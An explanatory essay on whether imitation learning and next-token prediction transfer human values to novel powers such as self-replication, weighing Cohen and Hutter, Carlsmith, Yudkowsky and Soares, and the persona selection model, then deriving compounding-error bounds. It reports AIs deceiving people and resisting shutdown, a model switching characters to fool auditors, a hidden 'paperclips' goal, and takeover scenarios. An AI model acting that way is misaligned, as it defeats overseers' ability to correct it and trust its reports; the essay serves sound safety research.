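# Whether learning to imitate people passes on human values in situations no person has faced

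## What imitation learning is and what it would mean for values to carry over

In imitation learning, engineers record what a demonstrator, usually a person, did in many situations, then train an AI system to act the same way. Researchers have used the method since the 1980s in self-driving cars, and later in robots and game-playing programs. It is also the first stage in making the language models behind today's chatbots, which learn by predicting text that people wrote. Systems trained this way clearly pick up a good deal of human skill. People disagree about whether they also pick up human values (whatever makes a person favor some outcomes and actions over others across many situations), and whether those values would hold in situations no person has ever faced.

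The dispute bears on whether a very powerful system derived from people would be safer than one built without human examples. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten human survival. They want regulators to treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, which engineers train to be as competent as possible. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that people are agents with goals, not all of them benign, so we should expect a system trained on human text to absorb self-preservation and power-seeking. Both positions assume that training passes on some human traits. *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book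 on AI extinction risk, is more pessimistic. It accepts that the training makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking but says this "doesn't help much".

Suppose engineers record everything a conscientious doctor does at work for years (her notes, her prescriptions, what she tells patients) and train a system to copy her. The system does well. Then, because it is software, it gains the ability to start more copies of itself on other computers, something the doctor could never do.

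This matters even if the copy is no cleverer than the doctor. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, see no reason to think pure imitation would make a system more capable than the people it imitates. They may be right about skill, but that doesn't limit the system's power. Bengio and colleagues point out that self-replication alone might let an imitator do more than humans can. Ten thousand copies of an ordinary doctor, working day and night, could do far more than one doctor.

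### Copying as prediction

Behavior cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning: predict the demonstrator's next action from the situation, then take the predicted action. Write $s$ for a situation, $a$ for the action the demonstrator took in it, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the system gives to that action, where $\theta$ stands for the system's adjustable numbers. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this loss as small as possible over $N$ recorded actions:

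$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the system gave to what the demonstrator did. The formula works for any demonstrator. *LM-GRASP* (2026) uses it to train a system that puts jobs in order by imitating a search program.

Suppose the doctor's records show that she ordered a blood test for a tired patient, told another patient that she had misread his scan, and declined to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold. The half-trained copy gave these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, about 1.07. Most of the loss comes from the antibiotic entry, so training can reduce it most by improving that prediction. If the probability of declining rises to 0.6 and the others stay the same, the loss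 falls to about 0.48.

The system scores best when it matches the doctor's habits, including her faults. If she orders the blood test in four out of five identical cases, the loss is lowest when the copy gives it a probability of 0.8, even if ordering it every time would be better medicine. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, stress that their analysis does not assume an optimal demonstrator. The learner in their setting also never observes a reward, so it gets no direct information about what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. The records show that the doctor declined to prescribe the antibiotic, but the copy can at best infer whether she was worried about drug resistance or about an audit.

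The formula also contains no term for situations missing from the records, so two copies with the same loss could behave quite differently when they gain the power to replicate.

The same loss trains a language model when pages of text replace the doctor's charts. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the page. If a letter runs "I am sorry, I misread your" and the next word is "scan", the model's loss on that word is minus the log of the probability it gave to "scan". *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss, applied to text, and Foster and colleagues call that form of cloning the basis of language modeling.

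Unlike the doctor's copy, a language model learns from an enormous number of demonstrators at once. As Bengio and colleagues note, the text it receives tends to make its output resemble that of a particular sort of person. It will continue a page that reads like the doctor's notes roughly as she would, and a page that reads like a swindler's letters just as faithfully. "Human values" is therefore ambiguous for such a system, which is one reason to start with a single conscientious doctor.

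### From base model to assistant

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict mostly human-written text. A model that has had only this training is called a base model. Base models are the closest to pure imitators among large language models.

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant, as Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains. Someone writes a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", puts the request in the user's part, and lets the model predict the Assistant's reply. The Assistant is then a persona, a character with recognizable traits that the model can produce much as it can produce a character in a story. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request.

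Post-training is the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Some of it is still imitation of worked examples of good replies. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a higher score. The score can come from a second network trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It can also come from a rule that compares the model's output with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains.

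A score can reward behavior that conflicts with the demonstrations. Suppose engineers train the doctor's copy further with reinforcement learning, using patient satisfaction as the score. Patients who ask for antibiotics may well be happier when they get them. If so, the copy will learn to prescribe them, even though it had learned from the records to decline.

Today's assistants are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement learning agents trained with a penalty that grows as their probabilities drift from those of a purely predictive base model. Bengio is a co-author, so optimists and pessimists about imitation agree on this point. The non-imitative share of training is also growing. Anthropic reports that post-training increased substantially in scale during 2025,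 and leaves open whether such training gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text. A chatbot's good or bad conduct is therefore only indirect evidence about imitation, because the later training could have caused it.

### Unfamiliar situations

A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the ones the training examples came from. The doctor's copy could end up in such a situation in several ways, and what anyone can do about it depends on how it got there.

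A system trained to copy a doctor could end up in unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. If it sets a dose a little too high and the patient reacts badly, the chart will show a problem that the doctor rarely caused and so rarely had to treat. Spencer and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe how one mistake leads a learner into states where another is more likely, a process known as compounding error. Engineers can still show the doctor the chart, ask what she would do, and add her answer to the training data.

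The records may also leave out a situation that other people have faced. She may never have worked through an epidemic, but other doctors have, and many of them wrote about it, so more data can fill the gap. A language model learns from a vast range of authors, so it has fewer gaps of this sort than a copy of one doctor would have. But it fills them with other people's conduct, and some of those people were less conscientious than she is.

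There are also situations that no person has faced, such as having the power to run ten thousand copies of oneself, so no record exists of what a doctor would do in them. A language model will have learned from fiction and philosophy about duplicated minds, but a novelist who writes about a doctor with ten thousand copies is demonstrating how to write a novel rather than how a doctor would act. Asking a real doctor helps only a little, because what she thinks she would do is weaker evidence than watching her do it.

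The line between situations people have faced and those no one has faced is blurry. For an AI system, starting copies of itself is somewhat like hiring staff or opening a second clinic, which many people have done. How much this similarity helps human values carry over depends on what the system learned from those familiar cases.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes two ways a system can fail outside its training data. It may become incompetent, or it may remain competent and advance a goal that nobody intended. The standard example of the second, which Bengio and colleagues retell, is a video-game agent rewarded for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and still ran to the end of the level.

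That agent learned from rewards, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) defines the failure so that it applies to any learning framework, including imitation. An incompetent copy of the doctor would replicate itself badly, and somebody would probably notice. But a competent copy that had learned the goal of keeping the appointment book full might run ten thousand busy clinics where patients got steadily worse.

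### Four things "passing on values" can mean

People who disagree about whether imitation passes on human values are often talking about different claims. The weakest is that the copy makes the same choices as the doctor. The loss measures this, at least within the records, and Cohen and Hutter's main argument requires nothing more. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that took over and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation. This argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside the imitator, but it does require the imitation to stay good in situations outside the records. Motives matter because they are the most obvious reason why it might. For example, one can guess how the doctor would behave in a strange hospital because she would still care about her patients there.

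Next, the copy might represent the concepts behind the doctor's values, such as consent, harm and honesty. There is good reason to expect this of a strong predictor, since people's conduct is hard to predict without these concepts. *The persona selection model* gives an example from a base model's writing. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David weighs helping a friend against protecting his own ambitions, and writes a lukewarm reference. To write that, the model needed some understanding of loyalty and ambition, but it doesn't follow that the model is loyal or ambitious. Both a detective who specializes in medical fraud and a person who commits it may understand a doctor's duties better than most doctors do.

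A stronger claim is that the concepts move the copy, meaning that they affect what it does across many situations and not only what it can describe. Cohen and Hutter draw this distinction for reinforcement learners, which could work out what people want and still select their actions by expected reward. In an imitator, the gap between understanding what people want and acting on it is narrower, because its estimate of what the doctor would do also determines what it does, but the gap may not close entirely. The copy could decline the antibiotic because the harm of drug resistance weighs in its processing much as it weighs with her, or because charts that look like this one usually end in "declined". These two reasons would lead to different decisions once the copy can replicate, when no chart looks like the ones in the records. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (David Krueger, 2019)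 also raises the possibility that a competent imitator of human decisions will contain a planning process of its own.

It would be very valuable for an AI to be moved by the right things, even if its values matched human values only roughly. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the challenge of ensuring that an AI's motivations generalize safely to inputs outside its training the first time safety depends on it. He thinks less human-like motivations make this harder.

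The strongest claim is that the doctor's values still guide the copy after much further learning. Continual learning, meaning lasting change in what a system knows and can do while it is in use, would keep altering the parameters learned in the original training. Unless engineers deliberately kept the doctor's records in the training data, these later updates would not draw on her example. A person can likewise enter medicine out of concern for patients and, after thirty years of billing targets, practice mainly to meet them. The copy could learn much faster than the doctor, and ten thousand copies could be learning at once, each from its own caseload. Some might keep her concern for patients while others lose it.

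## Arguments over whether predicting people makes a system like a person

Nobody has seen what a pure imitator of people would do with a kind of power that no person has had, so people can only argue about it. Optimists reason either from what a good copy would do or from what a system must learn to copy well. Pessimists reply that predicting people is different from being a person, and that a system could predict people extremely well without acquiring anyone's motives.

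### A takeover would be a poor imitation

In steps, the basic argument that Cohen and Hutter give for the safety of imitators is:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. So a system that took total control and then caused or allowed extinction would be easy to tell apart from any human.
4. An advanced system trained to imitate humans will probably imitate them well.
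5. So it will probably not do this.

They use the argument to put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts disaster. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, which they consider a safe target, so an account of how disaster would happen should have to be plausible at every step. Most of their paper rebuts six such accounts, mainly about processes inside the imitator that pursue goals of their own.

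The first step gives less support than it seems to. Nobody has taken control of humanity, but nobody has been able to, and many conquerors went as far as they could. Similarly, the fact that the doctor never seized a hospital network shows little about what she would do with ten thousand copies of herself. One could answer that people usually gain power slowly and care less about extra wealth as they get richer, so a faithful copy would stop far short of ruling the world. That is easier to believe of the doctor than of everyone whose writing goes into a language model.

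The second step is stronger because it doesn't depend on a lack of opportunity. Extinction would kill the victor's own family and friends, and few people would choose that however powerful they became. So the argument is fairly strong against extinction but weak against tyranny. Cohen and Hutter argue only against extinction, and their conclusion doesn't cover a copy that ruled everyone but kept them alive.

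The fourth step could make the argument circular, depending on which situations "imitate well" covers. If it covers only situations like those in the doctor's records, the conclusion doesn't follow, because she never has total power in those records. If it covers every situation, including total power, then accepting the step means assuming most of what the argument was supposed to show. The argument still needs a reason to expect good imitation in familiar situations to extend to total power.

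Cohen and Hutter give part of a reason in their reply to Krueger's worry that an imitator might mistake human planning for optimal planning. They say that a model that acted like a human in most contexts and like a perfect optimizer in a few special ones would be a complicated account of the data, and learning favors simpler accounts. For the doctor's copy, the rule "do what she would do until you can replicate, then seize the hospitals" is more complicated than "do what she would do" because it adds an exception that no record supports.

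This argument from simplicity works well against that rival, but less well against the rule "write whatever usually ends a chart like this", which has no exception in it and gives no guidance once the charts stop looking familiar. A copy that had learned this rule would probably use its new power aimlessly, which could be very bad for patients but is far from a competent takeover. Simplicity is therefore a reason to doubt that a pure imitator would plan a takeover, but it doesn't show that the copy would treat people as the doctor would.

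Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove a result closer to what the argument needs, but for an unusual imitator. It deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to query the demonstrator about what to do. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the proof puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator acting instead. Ordinary language models don't query a demonstrator in this way. Even if they did, the doctor would be guessing too, because she has never run ten thousand copies of herself.

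Some researchers would worry even about a perfect copy of a person. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous.

### Human concepts come early

Cohen and Hutter's argument is about conduct, but Carlsmith gives a reason to expect something human-like behind the conduct as well. Developers first train a model to predict a vast amount of human writing, and to do this the model has to learn early what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". Carlsmith argues that because the model has these concepts while training is still shaping whatever motives it ends up with, those motives are more likely to be built out of them.

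He contrasts this with natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare to AI training. Evolution selected people for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well a creature's genes spread through its own offspring and its relatives' offspring. But it could not have made people want fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI developers are in a better position because a model probably has the concepts they want it to care about well before training ends.

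An obvious objection is that a system can know what people want without caring about it, like a genie who fully understands a wish but grants it in a harmful way. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible. He claims only that concepts learned early make human-like motives more likely, which is hard to dispute but also hard to quantify.

Another limit is that a model learns about spite and greed as early as it learns about honesty, because novels, court reports and gossip contain all three. It also can't predict a liar's next sentence without some idea of what the liar is hiding. If motives are built from concepts learned early, the argument gives a reason to expect human motives in general, and something else has to select the decent ones.

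It's also unclear how far a shared concept extends to new situations. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *The persona selection model* suggests that whatever a model uses to classify something as a "sandwich" is probably equivalent to what a person uses. Where the two differ, the commenter thinks, it is probably because people also differ from each other, as with "virtuous". But many of the words people use to describe values are like "virtuous". Two doctors who agree about consent in every ordinary case might disagree about whether one of 10,000 copies of a doctor can consent for the rest. A model that had learned the concept perfectly from both of them still couldn't settle the question from what it had learned.

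Carlsmith also draws on how AI systems have behaved. He is struck that developers have so easily produced fairly human-like, well-behaved assistants with simple methods, and that this behavior has carried over so well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs. He thinks pessimists often count evidence selectively, citing the erratic Bing chatbot Sydney as a sign that alignment is hard without counting the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easy. When he wrote, he had seen AIs deceive people and resist shutdown, but mostly for reasons a person could recognize, such as finishing a task, being helpful or staying in existence. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a truly strange goal, but warned that this could change fast.

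He is nonetheless far from sure that current AIs have human-like motives. He finds it quite plausible that their motives would turn out to be strange if we understood how they make decisions, and he describes some published chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) as creepy. He is optimistic for a different reason, which is that he thinks an AI can be safe if it reliably refuses to go rogue, even if its reasons for refusing are quite unlike a person's. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on this in AIs smarter than people.

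### Simulators and characters

Carlsmith, like Cohen and Hutter, discusses what *the* system would do or want, as if it had a single set of values. In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that this is the wrong way to think about a language model. In the blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, early writers on AI safety had expected an advanced AI to be an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that follows orders, or an oracle that answers questions. Janus thought that GPT, OpenAI's series of language models, was none of these. In janus's view, GPT continues texts much as physics continues events, and calling it an agent whose goal is to complete text is about as useful as calling physics an agent whose goal is to obey physical law.

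In one of janus's examples, a user asks the model a question and gets a dumb answer, then asks how a super-smart AI would answer and gets a smart one. The model was continuing a text both times, but only the second text indicated that a smart speaker would answer.

This view separates the simulator from the characters it simulates. Alexander says that if the model writes "I like you", it neither likes the reader nor lies about it, because it is predicting what a certain character would say. If the character had been Darth Vader, the model would have written a threat instead. So whether human values carried over to a base model depends on whether the question is about the characters or the simulator. The characters have values in the sense that characters in novels do, and those values are as varied as the authors', but on this view the simulator has none.

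Alexander illustrates the second half with a text about an old manuscript at Oxford. A person whose job was to predict the next line might phone the librarian there. GPT doesn't consider doing this, though it could probably explain how to make the call. He worries more about the characters that a powerful enough model could simulate. One could have bad goals, and even a helpful one might decide to take over the world to help people more effectively, including those who don't want help.

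Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic develop this picture in *The persona selection model* (February 2026). They argue that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and both real and invented AI systems. Post-training, they say, then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished model behaves.

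On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers reward a reply, the model shifts toward a character who would have given it. That would explain why training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a desire to harm people, since a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in other ways. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that assistants also pick up traits from human story characters who resemble them.

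Some odd behavior fits the idea that predicting people makes a system like a person. One Claude model, when asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why any developer would reward such claims, but they make sense if the model builds the Assistant partly out of human characters.

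The model can also draw on non-human characters. When Marks and his co-authors started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about hiding its secret goal, the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI disasters. They find it extremely implausible that post-training gave the model such a goal. So models also learn people's ideas about how machines behave, which are often grim.

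If the thesis is right, the doctor's values would pass to her copy fairly easily. Developers would choose the conscientious doctor from among the characters the model can play and strengthen that character, and her values would carry over because they are part of it. Some evidence supports this last step. Researchers have found internal features that are active when a model reads about secretive or sycophantic people, and amplifying those features makes the Assistant behave the same way. This suggests that the concepts affect how the model behaves as well as how it represents people.

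### How much of the system is the character?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah say they don't know whether the persona explains everything, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that people in the field use as an image of an alien mind behind a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them, so it could drop the role in an extreme situation. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or the laws of physics in a simulated world, and only the characters have goals.

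The router falls in between. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, it might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The whole system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters cared about it. The three authors also describe how a system could deceive without any of its characters lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make Alice lie, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know, so an auditor who examined both characters would find them honest.

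Even if training left the doctor's character intact, her values would not govern the system if something else decided when the system acted as her.

Two arguments suggest that the persona accounts for most of an assistant's behavior. First, post-training may largely draw out abilities that the base model already has. Second, once a model can simulate people who pursue goals, reusing the same mechanisms is a simple way to produce an assistant that pursues goals, much as the same forelimb bones evolved to serve different purposes in different animals.

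One of their experiments shows how hard this is to check. In a message to the model, a user says they will give it an easy probability problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, and the model must continue it in the user's voice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal odds.

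A neutral simulator of a user flipping a fair coin should not favor the outcome the Assistant would like, so the bias toward that outcome counts against the view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor. But the same bias would appear if a shoggoth had absorbed the Assistant's preferences, if the Assistant's traits had leaked into the model's other characters, or if the model had learned to write stories in which things tend to go the Assistant's way.

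Outside of conversations, these models mostly behave like base models. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a programming notebook and continued the file. This is some evidence against a strong shoggoth, a hidden agent with steady goals, because such an agent would have little reason to continue the notebook.

The paper also describes where the persona might stop fitting the AI. More post-training could build goal-seeking machinery that doesn't derive from human characters. So could training for very unhuman work, such as directly operating hundreds of factories in different places. The paper lists traits that developers may want in an AI but that few fictional characters show, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. It proposes that developers write new role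 models with these traits and add them to the training data. That may well work, but the values for those situations would then come from what the developers wrote, since no one has lived through them.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that even if an AI plays a decent character now, it will not develop into a superintelligence with the values humans would converge on unless it also learns and grows the way humans do. The essay calls this problem fatal because it takes value to be fragile, so that getting values slightly wrong would lose most of what matters. Carlsmith's position partly answers this, since slightly wrong values are much less of a problem in an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power than in one that reshapes the world to its taste.

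### Predicting a person is harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the words "imitation" and "simulation" misdescribe how GPTs are trained, because the loss rewards a model for predicting what a particular person wrote, not for writing something a person might have written.

Yudkowsky gives examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. Suppose somebody multiplies 89 by 97 and posts the line "8633, 89, 97". A model reading from left to right gets 8633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict the rest. With large enough primes, a computer could still do the multiplication easily, but factoring the product would be practically impossible. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the scientists themselves may not have foreseen. A person can spend an hour writing a rap verse that the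 model has to predict on the fly.

The difference between predicting a person and being one is clearer when the person makes mistakes. A doctor might make an error because she is tired. A system that can predict *which* error she will make is doing something she can't do. If it then makes the same error while imitating her, this doesn't show that it is error-prone. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is different from being a human and harder, so it would be surprising if it produced something that thinks as humans do.

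Much of Yudkowsky's argument is right, and it shows that a model trained on human text need not stop at human ability. The argument is weaker when it moves from the task GPTs are given to how they think. A commenter on his post objects that he defends the claim that GPTs have a prediction *task* but concludes that GPTs *are* predictors, which is a claim about what training produced. The commenter adds that if the point is that GPTs think differently from people, it mostly matters whether their task is different, not whether it is harder.

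A task can also be impossibly hard to do perfectly even though the part a system actually learns is easy. If rock-paper-scissors players saw each other's moves in advance, but in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A player could still win a third of the time without learning any cryptography.

A predictor with limited computing power has to use it where it improves predictions. Trying to predict the doctor's random errors would be a waste, but some of her errors are systematic. Suppose she converts pounds to kilograms by halving, so that she records a patient of 154 pounds as 77 kilograms instead of 70 and sets the dose ten percent too high. The simplest way to predict her doses is to halve the weight too, so learning to predict her makes the system more likely to work as she does. Her concern for patients is also systematic and shapes thousands of her decisions,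 so a predictor would gain a lot from having something that plays the same role. But the system could estimate what a concerned doctor does without being concerned itself, whereas it can't calculate half the weight without halving it.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* draws a more hopeful conclusion from the difference between predicting and imitating. A predictor can predict the behavior of people unlike any it has seen, because it can predict that such people would exist under some condition. In principle, one could use it to predict how a conscientious doctor would act after years of running ten thousand copies of herself, though nobody could check the prediction against a record.

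### The actress and the drunks

In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict all the drunks in a bar, each as an individual. They argue that she might become very good at acting drunk, but she would not become drunk, and she would not feel drunk if someone asked her to perform one of her predictions.

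Now suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, as training adjusts a network. If an adjustment made her drunk, she would think less clearly and might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, and the adjuster would learn not to make that change again. So training should favor a predictor that stays sober while predicting drunken characters.

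People sometimes predict others by becoming a little like them. To guess how Alice will act when she is angry, you can let part of yourself get angry and see what you feel like doing. Yudkowsky and Soares say this works because human brains share a basic structure, so each of us can use our own as a template for someone else's. A network starts without such a template, so it has to learn what anger does from scratch, and they think the most effective way to do so won't involve getting angry.

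They apply this even to a model trained only on the kindest things people have ever said. They write that such a model might move them to tears, but "it wouldn't be real".

Drunkenness is a convenient example for people who argue that a system can predict humans without becoming like them, because being drunk makes anyone worse at predicting. Concern for patients doesn't have that effect, so training would be less likely to remove it. Training would still discourage it somewhat, because a network that cared about patients whichever doctor it was predicting would make the callous ones too kind, and its loss would rise. To predict many people well, a network has to keep one person's values out of its predictions of another.

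The actress argument and the simulator view largely agree about base models. Neither expects the network as a whole to share the values of any one character. They disagree about what happens when developers do a great deal of further training on a single character. An actress who has to play every drunk in the bar needs a sober self to keep them straight. It's less clear why she would need that self if she played one conscientious doctor all day and training only made her a better doctor.

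The claim about templates also weakens as training goes on. A network may start with nothing human in it, but after learning to predict millions of people it has plenty of machinery it can reuse to predict the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an additional argument that the system producing a persona comes to resemble that persona. The persona view's point about reuse is one, though it shows only that merging the two would be simple, not that training merges them.

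### What a training goal reveals about the result

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues against people who say that AIs don't really think because they only predict the next token. His reply is also relevant to Yudkowsky's inference from the training task to the kind of mind it produces.

Alexander distinguishes the processes that shape a mind from the thinking that mind does. Evolution shaped the human genome for survival and reproduction, and according to a theory called predictive coding, much of the brain's learning works by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the errors. Yet a person doing a math problem is thinking about math, not sex or sensory data. Similarly, AI companies chose to train networks by next-token prediction, but the networks' inner workings need not resemble guesses about tokens.

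He takes an example from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space. He notes that the brain cells that track a person's location seem to use doughnut-shaped structures that are equally hard to picture. Strange low-level machinery is therefore weak evidence about whether the thinking built on it is human-like.

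Training a system to predict doesn't show that it thinks in an alien way, since prediction may have shaped human thinking too. It also doesn't show that the system has human motives. A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten makes roughly the second point, complaining that the idea of next-token prediction leaves out the motives for producing the token.

One of Alexander's own examples should worry anyone who hopes to rely on imitation. Evolution optimized the human brain for reproduction, yet a monk living in circumstances far from those that shaped his brain can swear an oath of celibacy. Similarly, training the doctor's copy to match her does not guarantee that it will match her once it can replicate.

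### Observations on which the two sides would differ

An AI's good behavior in ordinary situations is weak evidence of what it is really like, because a talented actress playing a good person would also behave well. But anyone who would treat an AI's cruelty as revealing what it is really like also has to give some weight to how rarely it is cruel.

The way systems fail is more informative. If Marks, Lindsey and Olah are right, dangerous behavior should look familiar and come from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a system with enough freedom should eventually pursue something that no person or fictional character would want. A strange goal would support their view only if nothing in the training text could have suggested it. The goal in the paperclip example sounded alien, but it almost certainly came from human writing.

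Strange mistakes are harder to interpret. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and one gave contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and his co-authors compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, but in either case is still trying to write a believable character. The author would be doing something else if the number were a coded message to readers. This explanation could account for almost any mistake, but it does predict that mistakes caused by limited ability should fade as models improve. Oddities that persisted in much more capable models, or became more organized, would suggest that something other than the character was causing them.

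Researchers could also have one model play several characters, some kind and some cruel, and offer each the same chance to gain power. If values belong to the characters, their choices should differ according to their traits. If all their choices led toward the same outcome, even for characters whose traits should rule it out, something other than the characters would probably be determining the choices.

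Researchers can test whether models copy human thinking as well as human motives. They can ask a base model to predict how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the same question step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's intelligence comes from copying the steps people take. As models approach Yudkowsky's ideal predictor, the human steps should help less and less, because the model would already have done better thinking of its own to predict them.

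Studies of the network's internals have so far found that post-training mostly reuses features the model already had. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. But Marks and his co-authors caution that current methods may be best at finding features that people can recognize, which are also the ones most likely to come from human text. A small number of unfamiliar features could also matter a great deal if they determined which character controlled the model's behavior.

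The two sides differ most over situations with no story or role model to follow, such as the doctor's copy gaining the power to replicate. On the persona view, someone who had watched the copy on the ward for a year should be able to guess fairly well what it would do next, just as the doctor's colleagues could with her. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, that year would mainly have shown how well the copy could play the part of the doctor.

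## How small copying errors grow

Researchers can prove results about how far an almost perfect copy strays during a long series of ordinary decisions, which is an easier question than what the doctor's copy would do with new powers. The answer matters for values too, because compounding errors can carry a copy into unfamiliar situations long before anyone gives it new powers.

### How one mistake can cost a whole run

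Suppose the copy makes $T$ decisions in a row. On charts from the doctor's own practice, it chooses a different action from hers a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem for any cost between 0 and 1 per step:

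$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator and $\hat{\pi}$ is the imitator.

The reasoning is short if the doctor always acts the same way in the same situation. Until its first mistake, the copy sees the charts she would have seen, so $\epsilon$ accurately describes its error rate. The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ decisions is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. After a mistake, the copy may face charts unlike any in its training, and in the worst case it receives the maximum penalty of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two bounds gives $T^2\epsilon$.

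Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$. If mistakes are equally likely at every step and the copy never recovers from its first one, the chance that it is off course at step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$. Adding up these chances gives the average number of steps it spends off course:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If the copy recovers at once from every mistake, it is off course for only $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ step on average. Both copies have the same error rate on the doctor's charts, so we could not tell them apart by testing them on those charts.

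The theorem's limit for this case is 100 steps, the entire run. A copy can reach that limit, though it looks too pessimistic next to 37. One that always gets the first decision wrong, but would match the doctor on all the others, also errs on 1 percent of her charts. If it can't recover, it spends all 100 steps off course.

Some tasks fall in between. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example, in which each output builds on the one before, so a mistake persists until another reverses it. His formula gives about 29 wrong outputs in 100 for the same error rate.

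The quadratic growth is easier to see when mistakes are rare. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and no recovery, a run of 100 steps includes about 4.9 steps off course on average. Doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples that average, to about 18.8.

The extra cost depends on how well the demonstrator could recover from the imitator's mistakes. Ross and colleagues let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterward. The extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$, provided $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the imitator reaches. If the doctor can correct a wrong dose within a visit or two, $u$ is small. If the dose does lasting harm, $u$ may be as large as the maximum cost of the rest of the run, and the bound is no better than before.

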